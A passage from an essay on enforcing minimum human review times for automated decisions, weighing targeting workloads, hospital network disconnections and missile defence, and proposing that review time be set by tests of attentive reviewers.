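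A minimum review time is the easiest of these remedies to enforce. An inspector can check the length of the review window in the system's settings, and if it is too short, the organisation has broken the rule regardless of what the supervisor did. The rule would also expose understaffing. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 21 people each working an eight-hour shift. An army can provide that many staff for strikes it plans in advance.

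More time alone doesn't help a supervisor who lacks information or isn't paying attention, and delay can do harm. If the hospital extended its window from thirty seconds to five minutes, each real attacker would get up to four and a half more minutes on the network, or up to about 74 hours a year across 990 correct disconnections. For missile defence, even one extra minute could be too long. A sensible rule would base the review time on tests of how long attentive people need with the information they actually get. Where waiting that long would be too dangerous, the rule would forbid the organisation to record the supervisor's silence as a review.
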